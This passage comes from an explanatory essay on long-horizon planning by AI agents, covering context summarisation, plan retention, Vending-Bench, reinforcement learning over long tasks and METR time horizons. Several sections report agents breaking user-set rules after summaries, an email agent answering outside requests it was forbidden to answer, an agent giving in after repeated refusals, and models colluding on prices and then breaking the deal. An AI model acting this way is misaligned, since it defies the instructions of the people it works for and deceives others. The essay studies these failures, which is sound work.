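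Summaries increased violations most for company-specific rules, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 points for general safety norms. Models often follow general norms, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, without being told. But most constraints in a long plan are specific to the situation, such as which folder the agent shares with others, and an agent can't learn these from general training.

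The test deliberately used short summaries, so 30% is not an estimate for a typical agent. With a 300-word limit, 88% of summaries kept the rule, compared with only 23% at 15 words. But a long run contains many summaries. If each has an independent 88% chance of keeping a rule, the rule survives ten summaries 28% of the time and thirty summaries 2% of the time. In a test with repeated summaries, violations reached 78% after four rounds.

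Chen's remedy is to copy the rule word for word into each new window. This took about 47 tokens and brought violations back to zero for all seven models. In a separate test with three models, agents still completed 99% of the requests that the rules allowed. The method works only if someone recognises that a rule is important and can quote it. It wouldn't have helped the traveller on her way to Lyon, who never wrote down that she needed money for the trip home.

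### Why the plan alone is not enough

If summaries lose information, a harness could at least preserve the plan. Mehta and Datta (2026) tried this in *Plans Fade Fast*, using Llama 3.1 70B in ALFWorld, the simulated household. With the full history, the agent succeeded in 56.7% of 150 runs. When the harness kept only the basic instructions and the four latest messages, the success rate fell to 22.0%. When it also kept the plan, the rate was 20.7%, or two fewer successful runs.

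A plan to find an egg, heat it and put it on the table doesn't record which cupboards the agent has already searched or what it is holding. An agent that keeps only the plan can therefore lose track of its progress. The model is old, and the surviving records don't allow a proper estimate of the margin of error, but a gap of about 35 points is large enough to take seriously.

Mehta and Datta also compared the model's activations with and without the plan in an otherwise identical history. The difference was large just before the first action after the plan and about a quarter as large before the second. The model had not necessarily forgotten the plan, because its first action and its comments on that action already reflected the plan and were present in both versions of the history. In an exploratory test of Qwen3, which reasons in writing, the difference grew over time.

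The plan can still help a harness decide what else to keep. In *HiAgent* (Hu, Chen and colleagues, 2025), the agent names a subgoal before it acts. Once the agent judges the subgoal complete, a model replaces the detailed actions and results with a short summary that includes whether the agent achieved it. Details of the current subgoal stay in full, and the agent can retrieve the full record of an earlier one. An agent changing a tyre would keep "the flat wheel is off" and drop the steps it took to remove each nut.

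Hu and colleagues tested this with GPT-4 Turbo on five kinds of task, with at most 30 steps each:

| Task | Success with full history | Success with HiAgent | Reduction in context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 30% | 60% | 33% |
| Gripper (moving objects between rooms) | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Tyreworld (changing a tyre) | 10% | 60% | 26% |
| Barman (mixing drinks) | 10% | 30% | 33% |
| Jericho (text adventures) | 5% | 10% | 33% |
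| **Average** | **21%** | **42%** | **35%** |

The agent also needed 3.8 fewer steps on average. These runs were short enough for the full history to fit in the window, so HiAgent's advantage came from a tidier context, not from avoiding overflow. In Blocksworld, fewer than 10% of the full-history agent's chosen actions after step 20 were possible, compared with more than 80% for HiAgent. Removing finished work from the context probably also helps because errors left there tend to cause more errors.

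On the tyre task, an agent that named subgoals but kept its full history succeeded 40% of the time, so naming subgoals accounts for 30 of the 50 points gained and hiding old details for the other 20. Success fell from 60% to 30% when the harness kept only the last result of each subgoal instead of a summary, and to 50% when the agent couldn't look up old records. All these rates are multiples of ten, which suggests there were about ten problems, so a 10-point difference may come from a single problem.

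Together, the two studies suggest that an agent can do without most of its history if it keeps an accurate account of the current situation. The nested phrases of premise 2 help with this as well as with planning, because each time the agent completes a phrase, it can replace a long record with the outcome.

### How longer tasks fail

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, lengthened tasks that an agent could already do. They either inserted necessary steps, such as checking permissions before changing a file, or joined several tasks into one. GPT-5-mini and Claude Sonnet 4 worked on websites, at a computer's command line, with databases, and with two simulated robot arms. Of 3,132 runs, 1,995 failed.

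Success rates often fell sharply after a small increase in task length. With the robot arms, GPT-5-mini's success rate fell from 93% on the shortest tasks to 41%, 26% and 7% as the tasks grew. Small independent errors can't explain the drop from 93% to 41%, because an agent doing two of the shortest tasks independently would complete both about 86% of the time.

A language model then read the failed runs and sorted them into seven categories:

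- **Environment:** the surroundings change, or the agent fails to notice that an action had no effect.
- **Instruction:** the request is unclear, or the agent misses part of it.
- **Planning:** the agent chooses the wrong steps or the wrong order.
- **False assumption:** the agent relies on something it never checked.
- **Forgetting:** the agent stops following an instruction that is still in its context.
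- **Memory limitation:** information the agent needs has dropped out of its context.
- **Accumulated error:** an early mistake distorts the later steps.

To check the labels, two experts independently sorted the same 40 failures. Their agreement with each other was 0.61, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the model's agreement with one of them was 0.84. The labels are therefore usable but may partly reflect one person's judgment.

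Planning errors were the most common failure in every setting. They made up 95% of failures with the robot arms, 79% with databases, 75% on websites, and 37% at the command line. The design of the tests explains part of this pattern. The agent with the robot arms had to write its whole plan before anything moved, so it had little chance to forget something or overlook a change. At the command line, where the agent alternated between acting and observing, misunderstood instructions caused 26% of failures, the environment 17%, and memory limitations 15%.

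Wang and colleagues conclude that planning and memory failures come to dominate as tasks get longer. This is plausible, but they publish the shares by setting and by model, not by task length, so it isn't clear how large the shift is. Memory also depended heavily on the model. At the command line, it accounted for 25% of GPT-5-mini's failures, while Claude Sonnet 4 had only 2% across all its failures. Claude failed more often because it misread its surroundings, for example by carrying on after a command had failed. (One caption assigns the same totals to two older models, probably by mistake.)

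### A simulated year in business

In Vending-Bench, the testing company Andon Labs has an agent run a simulated vending machine business. The agent orders stock, sets prices and pays a daily fee. Runs of the original version could exceed 20 million tokens. According to the survey by Chen and colleagues, capable models made a profit in most runs, but every model sometimes fell into a "meltdown", a loop from which it rarely recovered.

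These breakdowns look more like a failure to recover from errors than a loss of information, since they had no clear connection with the context window filling up. If an agent almost never gets back on track, even a rare breakdown will eventually ruin a long run.

Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page describes the newer version, which adds dishonest suppliers and delayed deliveries, lasts a full simulated year, and averages each model's results over five runs. According to *Vending-Bench 2 Tests AI Long-Term Business Coherence*, the agent starts with $500, pays $2 a day, and goes bankrupt after missing ten daily payments. It exchanges 3,000 to 6,000 messages, but its context window holds only 69,000 tokens, and the harness automatically trims whatever no longer fits. The agent can write notes and set reminders. It produces 60 to 100 million tokens in a year, and even the lower figure would fill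 the window about 870 times.

An agent that stays in business for the whole year has therefore kept track of its affairs long after the original text left the context window. This is good evidence that a plan can outlast the window, but it is a weak test of planning depth, because most decisions are familiar ones, such as when to reorder drinks, and few depend on a long chain of consequences.

Andon Labs calculated that a good strategy could earn about $63,000 in the year, far more than the models of the time earned. It found that models were getting better at staying coherent but still fell short in analysis, which suggests that they were limited more by planning than by memory. Perception matters little here because the agent deals with suppliers and customers in text.

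In August 2026, Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* reported on a version in which three models ran competing machines and could email one another under pseudonyms. Claude Opus 5 finished with the highest average balance, $11,182. Competitors can take each other's customers, so this balance isn't comparable with that of an agent running the only machine. GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price to its rivals and soon sold below it. This would be a memory failure if the model had forgotten the agreement, but not if it broke the agreement on purpose, and which of these happened can't be determined from the sales figures alone.

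### Drift from the original goal

An agent can also carry out every step well while its goal gradually changes. Chen and colleagues treat this goal drift as a separate problem from declining accuracy and name summaries as one cause. Suppose a hospital asks an agent to reduce waiting times without turning patients away. After a few summaries, the goal may have become just "reduce waiting times", and an agent that pursues it competently will do harm.

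Agents can drift from their original instructions even when those instructions are still in their context. Wang and colleagues describe a case involving OpenClaw, an email agent whose user had told it never to answer requests from outside the organisation. After hundreds of turns of internal correspondence, it replied to a polite outside enquiry. In another case, an agent refused a request several times and then gave in to sustained emotional pressure.

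Experiments suggest the same. In research that Chen cites, Hadeliya and colleagues (2025) found that agents' refusals became unstable in long contexts. Gamage (2026) found that agents become less likely to obey prohibitions as a conversation grows, but keep following instructions to do something. This may be because following a positive instruction adds new examples of it to the text, whereas obeying a prohibition adds none. The agents in Chen's own experiment always followed a rule they could see, but their histories were only a few thousand tokens long.

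Some apparent drift may have a simpler cause. In three of the command-line runs that Wang and colleagues print, the agent abruptly stops its work and counts the files in the /etc folder. The same count in three different runs suggests a common source, such as an example in the instructions or the original task that the researchers had extended. The researchers, however, present one of these runs, in which the agent had been counting error messages in log files, as reasoning that gradually moved away from the task.

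A goal written in a file will have the same wording in ten years. The agent may still come to interpret it differently, but the harness can supply the original text each time instead of the latest summary. This is harder with a goal that exists only in a network's activations.

### How much belongs to the model and how much to the harness

HiAgent doubled GPT-4 Turbo's success rate without changing the model, so a harness can make a large difference. This result doesn't show that harnesses generally contribute more than models to an agent's performance. Chen and colleagues call measuring the two contributions separately the most consequential open measurement problem in their survey, and they found no controlled comparison that could settle it.

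The surveyed research concentrates on harnesses, with 338 papers on coordinating agents and 245 on recovering from errors. This focus may only reflect that harnesses are easier to change than models. More elaborate harnesses also don't always perform better. Splitting a task into more pieces can leave individual steps with guidance that doesn't fit them.

A proper comparison would run several models in several harnesses on the same long tasks. Chen did something similar on a small scale by having one model write the summary and another act on it. The figures show how often the agent broke a company rule, with 15 sessions for each combination:

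| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

The model that writes the summary affects violations about twice as much as the model that acts on it. The average violation rate ranges from 9% to 60% depending on the writer, and from 29% to 55% depending on the acting model. Chen concludes that only the writer matters, which is too strong given the second range. GLM's perfect record in the main experiment came largely from its own summaries, since it broke the rule in more than half the sessions when it used DeepSeek's.

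The table also shows why it is hard to separate the harness from the model. Summarising is part of the harness, but a language model does it, so a new model can improve the harness without changes to its code. Developers who train models to manage their own memory are moving part of the harness into the model. Other parts, such as files and clocks, will probably stay outside the model, because ordinary programs store text and keep time more reliably than models do.

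Little testing has examined how well these parts work together. The survey describes a study of 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications in which more than 70% of the testing effort went into tools and workflows and less than 1% into prompts. In a harness that summarises automatically, the summary prompt helps determine which parts of a long plan are kept.

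## Whether skill learned on short tasks carries over to long ones

A harness can keep a ten-year plan in a model's context, but the model still needs the skill to make such a plan and follow it. According to premise 4, training on short tasks is enough to give it that skill.

### One reward after 10 actions or after 1,000

Reinforcement learning makes the actions in an agent's successful attempts more likely. Suppose an agent gets each action right 99% of the time and receives a reward at the end only if every action was right. It would earn the reward in 90% of attempts at a 10-action task, but in only one of 23,000 attempts at a 1,000-action task. An agent early in training that gets 90% of its actions right would still complete 35% of the short attempts, but it would almost never complete a long one.

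GRPO, a common training method, scores each attempt against other attempts at the same task:

*A*ᵢ = (*R*ᵢ − mean of *R*) / (standard deviation of *R*)

Here *R*ᵢ is the reward for attempt *i*. If every attempt in a group fails, all the scores are zero and the agent learns nothing from that group. With eight attempts per group, about 55% of groups on the ten-action task contain both successes and failures, compared with about one in 2,900 on the 1,000-action task. *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching* (2026) reports a real case in which a single final reward left about 0.2% of attempts usable for training, while its proposed method left 95% usable.

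Even a usable attempt says little about which actions to repeat. If 999 actions are good and one is disastrous, the attempt fails, and GRPO makes all 1,000 less likely. Researchers call the task of working out which actions deserve the reward or the blame credit assignment. Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic ESOpt*, write the training signal from one attempt as

*ĝ* = (*R* − *b*) × Σₜ ∇ log π(*a*ₜ | *s*ₜ)

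where *b* is the typical reward and each term of the sum is the change to the network that would make action *a*ₜ more likely. One number, *R* − *b*, multiplies every term. If the terms are roughly uncorrelated, the variance of the signal grows in proportion to the number of actions, so averaging out the noise takes about 100 times as many attempts at 1,000 actions as at 10. That comes on top of the shortage of successes.

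People can grade every step instead of only the final answer. Chen and colleagues cite a comparison on mathematics problems in which this worked significantly better but required 800,000 human labels. In a ten-year plan, the graders would also have to know which early steps were good before anyone had seen the result.

More data doesn't necessarily help either. *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable* tested methods that learn from recorded experience, using datasets up to 1,000 times larger than usual. Many still levelled off well below the best possible performance, which the study attributes mainly to the length of the tasks.

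### From near goals to distant ones

*Horizon Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Myers, Ji and Eysenbach, 2025) gives premise 4 a mathematical form. An agent shows horizon generalisation if training on nearby goals makes it more successful at reaching distant ones. The paper connects this with planning invariance, which means that the agent acts the same way whether it is told the final goal or a waypoint on the route. A driver going from Paris to Marseille takes the same road out of Paris as one going to Lyon, because Lyon is on the way. An agent with this property gains nothing from a separate planner that gives it waypoints.

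Their theorem concerns an agent that estimates distances and always takes the action that leaves the shortest distance to the goal. The estimates must satisfy the triangle inequality,

*d*(*s*, *g*) ≤ *d*(*s*, *w*) + *d*(*w*, *g*)

so that going from *s* to *g* by way of *w* is never shorter than going directly. If such an agent acts optimally whenever the goal is closer than some distance *c*, it acts optimally for every goal. The proof works by doubling. A goal at a distance of up to 2*c* has a waypoint within *c*, and the agent already knows how to head for that. This extends its skill to 2*c*, then to 4*c*, and so on.

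The theorem applies only if the agent does short tasks well from every starting point, including situations it would reach only late in a long task. For a ten-year plan, the agent would have to be good at short tasks in the circumstances of year nine. Ngo's objection that a longer task is usually a different task applies to this assumption, and the theorem doesn't resolve it.

In practice, some success is lost with each doubling. Myers and colleagues trained simulated robots to reach goals within 10 metres and then measured how much of their success rate remained when the distance doubled. They compared a network built around the triangle inequality with a standard one:

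| Distance doubled | Four-legged robot in a maze, triangle inequality | Same robot, standard network | Humanoid, triangle inequality | Humanoid, standard network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 10 m | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 15 to 30 m | 93% | 10% | 69% | 60% |
| 25 to 50 m | 25% | 0% | 24% | 16% |

The design of the network matters, but even the better one lost most of its success on the last doubling. Myers and colleagues calculate that if an agent keeps at least half its success rate at each doubling, its reach, the area under the curve of success against distance, is infinite. An agent can meet this condition and still rarely succeed on long tasks. Going from one month to ten years takes about seven doublings, and an agent that kept exactly half each time would succeed less than 1% as often as at the start. An agent that kept 80% each time, roughly what their best method managed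 on a simpler navigation task, would succeed 21% as often. In the table, the share kept also seems to fall with distance, so both figures are probably too high. The researchers leave language-model agents to future work.

### The same decisions, but more of them

Long tasks are often harder in other ways too, so a fair test has to change only the length. In *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*, Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026) built tasks for language-model agents that share the same rules and kind of reasoning but require different numbers of actions. In Sudoku, for example, they can leave more cells empty. Increasing the length alone was enough to make training severely unstable. According to labindex's *horizon length*, performance could collapse altogether, and the main model was the small Qwen3-1.7B.

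Two changes restored stable training. Macro actions, a simple kind of option, let the agent do several things in one turn, such as filling in three Sudoku cells. Subgoals let it earn rewards for completing parts of the task. *On Training Large Language Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* reports that these changes improved performance on Sudoku, the sliding puzzle Rush Hour and web navigation.

Subgoals help by giving the agent more successes to learn from. Suppose a Sudoku has 45 empty cells, five in each of its nine blocks, and the agent gets each cell right 95% of the time. It completes the puzzle in 10% of attempts but any given block in 77%, so a reward for each block gives it far more successes. Macro actions presumably help by leaving fewer separate decisions to credit or blame for the result. They don't make success more frequent. If the errors are independent, filling in three cells at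 once still leaves the chance of completing the puzzle at 10%.

Agents trained with these changes also did better on puzzles longer than any in their training. WisPaper's *The Hidden Wall* (2026), an automatically generated summary of the study, describes a model that trained on puzzles with 20 to 30 empty cells and could solve puzzles with 45. It also reports that the agents did not generalise to puzzles that required a new solving technique.

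Sudoku is a favourable case for transfer from short tasks to long ones. After 15 correct moves, a puzzle with 45 empty cells has 30 left, and the agent has trained on puzzles of that size. Only the opening is unfamiliar, and it requires the same kind of reasoning. Christiano's suggestion that an agent could acquire resources today and follow its policy for the remaining 9,999 days relies on a similar reduction. It works if the agent already knows how to handle tomorrow's problem.

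The instability also depends partly on the learning method. Zheng and colleagues tested evolution strategies, which make a random change to all of a network's weights, run a complete attempt, and then shift the weights toward the changes that scored well. Each attempt tests one overall change, so the noise doesn't add up over the actions. On Sudokus that needed at least 5 or 10 moves, the method did about as well as standard reinforcement learning. At 15 moves it did better by 12.5 percentage points, but that is a difference of only four puzzles, because each length had just 32 test puzzles.

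### Chains of arithmetic problems

*h1* (Motwani, Ivanova and colleagues, 2025) makes long problems by joining short ones, so that the answer to each supplies a number in the next. In one example, a babysitter who earns $12 an hour makes $10 for 50 minutes of work. A wallet costs ten times that, or $100. A girl who wants to buy it has half the price, plus $15 from her parents and $30 from her grandparents, so she needs another $5. The 5 then becomes the number of pages in each letter a man writes to two friends twice a week, which comes to 1,040 pages a year. The model receives the whole chain at once and earns a reward only for the last answer.

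Qwen-2.5-3B, another small model, solved 82.8% of single problems before this training. If errors were independent, it would have solved 68.5% of chains of two and 56.7% of chains of three, but it solved only 35.1% and 20.1%. *Benchmarking the Residual* (2026) argues that the central question about long tasks is how full-length performance compares with what skill at the parts would predict. Motwani and colleagues attribute the gap to skills that single problems don't exercise, such as keeping track of intermediate results. Some of the gap may also come from the chaining itself, since a number carried over from one problem can be awkward to work with in the next.

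The researchers then compared several ways of training, with these success rates:

| Training | 1 problem | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.8% | 35.1% | 20.1% | 6.7% | 3.6% | 0% | 0.8% | 0% |
| Single problems only | 86.8% | 37.1% | 21.4% | 6.7% | 3.9% | 0.3% | 0% | 0% |
| Chains of five only | 82.7% | 43.4% | 20.4% | 3.2% | 1.5% | 0.3% | 0.3% | 0% |
| One to five, mixed | 82.8% | 12.7% | 2.0% | 0.5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
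| One to five, in order of length | 86.0% | 58.5% | 36.4% | 18.8% | 9.8% | 3.5% | 3.2% | 2.2% |

Practice on single problems barely helped with chains, which counts against the simplest version of premise 4. Gradually lengthening the chains during training helped a good deal, and some of the skill carried over to the next length. A model trained on chains of up to four problems solved 9.2% of chains of five, almost as many as the model that had trained on them. The gains on longer chains were small, and the model still failed on nearly all chains of six to eight. It stayed ahead of the original model on these chains even when each model had 128 attempts per problem, so luckier guessing alone doesn't explain its success.

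Motwani and colleagues also prove, in a simplified model, why the order matters. The ratio of training signal to noise is proportional to the number of attempts times the chance of success. That chance shrinks exponentially with length, so an agent that trains only at full length needs exponentially many attempts per update. If it masters each length before moving on, the number grows only linearly. Mastery is demanding, since finishing a 1,000-step task half the time requires getting each step right about 99.93% of the time before adding another. The model they actually trained moved on at much lower accuracy and still improved.

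Training on chained problems also improved performance on some tasks that were not chained. Success on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 5.1% to 10.5%, compared with 6.9% after training on single problems. Success on a set of logic problems rose from 22.9% to 47.1%, but success on geometry problems fell slightly, from 3.7% to 2.6%.

Developers have also lengthened tasks gradually for agents that use tools, much as Christiano had predicted. *Long-MDR* (2026) describes a research agent whose limit grows to 75 rounds of tool use. Starting with a high limit mostly prolonged attempts that had already gone wrong. *Thinking vs. Doing* (2025) similarly found that web agents learned slowly under a fixed limit of 20 steps. *Selecting Long-Horizon Trajectories for Reliable and Efficient Terminal-Agent Training* (2026) reports that training on all the longer examples didn't consistently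 make agents more reliable, so those examples need some selection too.

### Keeping every stretch short

Another approach keeps each stretch of reasoning no longer than those the model trained on. In *Reasoning Cache*, a model with 4 billion parameters reasons for a while, summarises its progress, and continues from the summary instead of the full text. It trained with a budget of 16,000 tokens. With a budget of 512,000 tokens, 32 times as many, its score on the HMMT 2025 mathematics competition rose from 40% to 70%.

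This method trains the agent to work better from its own notes. It is probably the most promising of these methods for very long tasks, because the agent only needs to be good at one stretch and one handover. But mathematics is an easy test of it, because the problem stays the same while the model thinks, and the model can reread the question at any time. Governance Decay found that a single summary was enough for agents to lose a rule, and a mathematics competition doesn't test for that.

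### What a model has to see in training

Commercial models have read so much text that nobody can tell whether a long task is new to them. In *The Physics of Multi-Turn Long-Horizon Planning*, Men, Jin and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by training language models from scratch on invented worlds. In each world, the agent combines ingredients into products, and those products into further products, using recipes it has to know from training. Short tasks take 1 to 5 steps, middle tasks 6 to 8, and long tasks 9 to 20.

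One experiment compared models that only named the next action with models that first wrote out which product they needed, which recipe makes it, and which of the available items fit. This written simulation raised average success by 9 points on short tasks, 39 on medium-length ones and 46 on long ones. The models that skipped it learned faster at first but levelled off much lower. Of the training experiments here, this one most directly supports the idea that words help with long plans.

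Another comparison varied the lengths of the training tasks. The researchers counted a task as solved if the model succeeded at least once in eight attempts. Models trained only on short tasks solved 93% of short tasks, under 1% of medium-length tasks and no long ones, although the short tasks contained the parts that the longer ones combine. Adding all the medium-length tasks to the training data raised success on long tasks to 2.7%. Also adding 5% of the available long examples raised it to 11.5%, and adding half of them raised it to 78.5%. Using all of them brought no further gain.

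Men and colleagues conclude that a small amount of long-task data "activates" long planning. That is fair for middle tasks, where 5% of the examples raised success from under 1% to 52%. Success on long tasks reached only 11.5%, which is weak support for the conclusion. The figures may also vary a good deal between training runs, because the same few long examples came with a drop in average success on middle tasks from 88% to 42%, which is hard to explain otherwise.

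These models failed at a kind of transfer that the Sudoku agents achieved, and planning depth may explain the difference. A longer Sudoku puzzle mostly adds more decisions of a familiar kind. In the invented worlds, a longer task also requires deeper planning, because the agent has to trace the recipe for the final product back through all its ingredients before it knows what to make first. Kim and colleagues also started with a model already trained on a large amount of ordinary text, which probably helped.

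Men and colleagues' result also appears to conflict with *h1*, where training on a mixture of lengths did badly. Their models learned by imitating correct solutions, and a long solution shows the right action at every step. The *h1* model was rewarded only for its final answer, so it learned nothing from long chains until it could already solve some of them.

Imitation, however, needs good examples. When two thirds of the solution patterns in the training data were inferior, the models could still do some short tasks but almost no medium or long ones. Later training can repair part of the damage. The researchers compared GRPO with a method in which a stronger "teacher" model grades every token of the student's own attempts. The teacher method worked for longer tasks and poorer starting points than GRPO, but beyond a certain point neither helped.

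### From days to years

The longest tasks in these controlled studies take a few dozen steps, and the models are small. Larger models presumably transfer more, though *R-Horizon*, which also joins problems into chains, found that even the most advanced reasoning models it tested did significantly worse on the chains. On this evidence, premise 4 is true of tasks somewhat longer than the training tasks that become familiar partway through, but it looks false of much deeper tasks unless the agent also trains on some of them.

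That is a serious restriction for plans that last years, because the methods that worked all need something unavailable at that scale. Gradual lengthening needs results from each stage before the next begins. Stages of 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32, 64 and 120 months would take almost 21 years, even if the agent made all its attempts at each stage in parallel and needed only one round of training per stage. The *h1* model had 200 rounds per stage. Learning from a teacher requires a teacher that can already do the task. *Marathoner* (2026), for example, first trains its model on very long tasks by having it copy a stronger model's successful runs, but there are no records of a model succeeding at a ten-year task.

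The delay in feedback depends on how much time a task spans, not on how many actions it takes. A software agent can take thousands of actions in a day and find out that evening whether the program works, so developers can keep lengthening its tasks. Simulators can shorten some longer delays, as with the vending machine business that covers a year in a single test run. But an agent choosing which trees to plant needs to know how a real forest will grow, and a simulated forest grows the way its programmers expect.

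*Revisiting the Horizon Length Hypothesis* examines the idea that training requirements grow with the length of a task and finds the empirical evidence inconclusive. It also notes that transferring skills from other tasks and gradually lengthening the tasks can reduce the training needed so much that simple extrapolations give poor estimates.

Historical records are the only full-length examples available, but the results on flawed data suggest that copying them is risky. Most real ten-year plans contain mistakes, and a model that imitates them will learn the mistakes too. Unlike a bare record of actions, a written history often explains which decisions turned out badly. A model that can read may therefore be able to learn from a failed plan without imitating it, but none of these experiments tested that.

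## How long a task agents now finish, and how reliably

The training experiments stopped at a few dozen steps, but commercial agents do much longer work. The usual measure of its length is METR's time horizon, which Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. It is usually quoted as how long humans take to do the tasks that an agent completes with a 50% success rate.

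### How METR calculates the horizon

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the method:

1. METR collects tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score.
2. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do each task as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. If one person took an hour and another took four, the result is two hours.
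3. The agent attempts each task six times, within limits on time and tokens. Reviewers check suspicious runs for cheating.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time, and reads off where the curve crosses 50% and 80%.

The curve has the form

ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)) = α − β log₂ *t*

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t*, α is larger for more capable agents, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *p* is 50%, the left side is zero, so log₂ *t* = α/β. When *p* is 80%, the left side is about 1.39, so log₂ *t* = (α − 1.39)/β. The two readings are therefore 1.39/β doublings apart.

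METR's first measurement of GPT-5, in August 2025, gave a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes (tdo, 2025, *tdko's Shortform*). Raising the success rate from 50% to 80% therefore meant choosing tasks less than a fifth as long. The two horizons imply a β of about 0.56, and the same curve reaches 99% at about half a minute. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few broken tasks could distort the result.

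The 80% horizon is a less reliable estimate than the 50% horizon. METR (2026) explains that the curve has only two parameters, too few to fit its top and bottom separately. If an agent starts to solve a few very long tasks, the fitted curve flattens and the 80% horizon can fall, even though the agent has become no worse at short tasks. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* argues that the 80% horizons are off by an order of magnitude.

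### From minutes to a working week

Kwa and colleagues' data showed the horizon of the best models doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* enlarged the set of tasks from 170 to 228, and the number that would take people at least eight hours from 14 to 31. Some of the new estimates were:

| Model | 50% horizon | Interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
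| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 1 hour | 32 minutes to 1 h 46 min |
| o3 | 2 h 1 min | 1 h 14 min to 3 h 21 min |
| GPT-5 | 3 h 34 min | 1 h 57 min to 8 h |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 h 20 min | 2 h 50 min to 12 h 9 min |

METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by more than an hour without any change to the model, mainly because METR had changed the tasks. The intervals are also wider for the longest estimates, because there are few tasks of that length. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally. She finds it more informative that the model at least sometimes solved 14 of the 19 software tasks estimated to take over eight hours, and solved four of them reliably. In May 2026, METR warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with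 the tasks it then had.

Its next set of measurements appeared that November, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues. The update added much longer tasks. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, cites a report in The Information that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles about every 3.6 months. (Faisal gives four months as the doubling time on the original chart, but METR's own figure was seven.)

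| Measurements | Doubling time | Growth in a year |
|---|---|---|
| Original tasks, 2019 to 2025 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| Time Horizon 1.1, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 update | about 110 days | 10 times |

All four rows show exponential growth, but at very different rates. Going from a working week to a working year of 2,000 hours would take three years at the slowest rate and about 17 months at the fastest.

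### How far to trust the chart

People have timed few of the long tasks. In Time Horizon 1.1, METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks lasting eight hours or more and used estimates for the rest. Faisal reports that the human times in the November 2026 set are also mostly estimates. The top of the chart therefore depends on experts' guesses about how long the work would take, which people often misjudge.

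*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) tested how much such uncertainty matters. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people would change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Accounting for people who tried a task and failed raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, presumably because when most people fail a task, the times of the few who finish it understate its difficulty.

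The doubling time remains valid because an error that affects every task equally moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope, though an error that grows with difficulty would change it. If METR tended to give its hardest tasks to its strongest people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short, and horizons have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

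Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, question the assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. They reanalysed the results of 26 models on the 228 tasks, allowing the relationship to be nonlinear. Difficulty rose steadily over most of the range but was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both tenfold increases cover the same distance on METR's chart. Their curves predicted results on tasks excluded from the fitting better than METR's did on all 12 measures they used.

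They don't dispute the exponential growth. When they plotted each model's general ability without converting it into human time, the points almost coincided with METR's original horizons. METR's line may therefore track progress well even where its labels in minutes and hours are wrong. But the tasks they analysed took people at most 30 hours, and the same relationship may not hold for longer ones. If there is another flat stretch, perhaps at 50 to 500 hours, measured horizons could rise quickly across it with little real improvement.

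Past data also don't settle how time horizons will grow. *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four trends to the Time Horizon 1.1 data. All four fit about equally well, but they diverge strongly after the last data point.

### A constant failure rate

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simple explanation for the time horizon in response to the 2025 paper: an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of the task, counted in human time. This is the formula *p*ᵗ with minutes in place of steps. The agent then has a half-life *h*, like a radioactive atom, and its chance of finishing a task of length *t* is

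*P*(*t*) = (1/2)ᵗᐟʰ

An agent with a half-life of two hours finishes 71% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks, 25% of four-hour tasks and 6% of eight-hour tasks. The 80% horizon is always 0.32 times the half-life, or about 39 minutes for this agent, and the 99% horizon is about one seventieth of the half-life, or 1.7 minutes.

For GPT-5's first readings, the half-life model and METR's curve give these chances of success:

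| Human time | Half-life of 137 minutes | METR's curve |
|---|---|---|
| 25 minutes | 88% | 80% |
| 2 h 17 min | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 9% | 26% |
| 40 hours | 1 in 190,000 | 9% |

A half-life model and METR's model agree near 50% success but differ enormously at the end of the range that matters for long plans, so the 50% horizon can't be used to decide which is right. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler (2026)* compared the two on mathematical programming problems and found similar rankings and horizons of the same order of magnitude.

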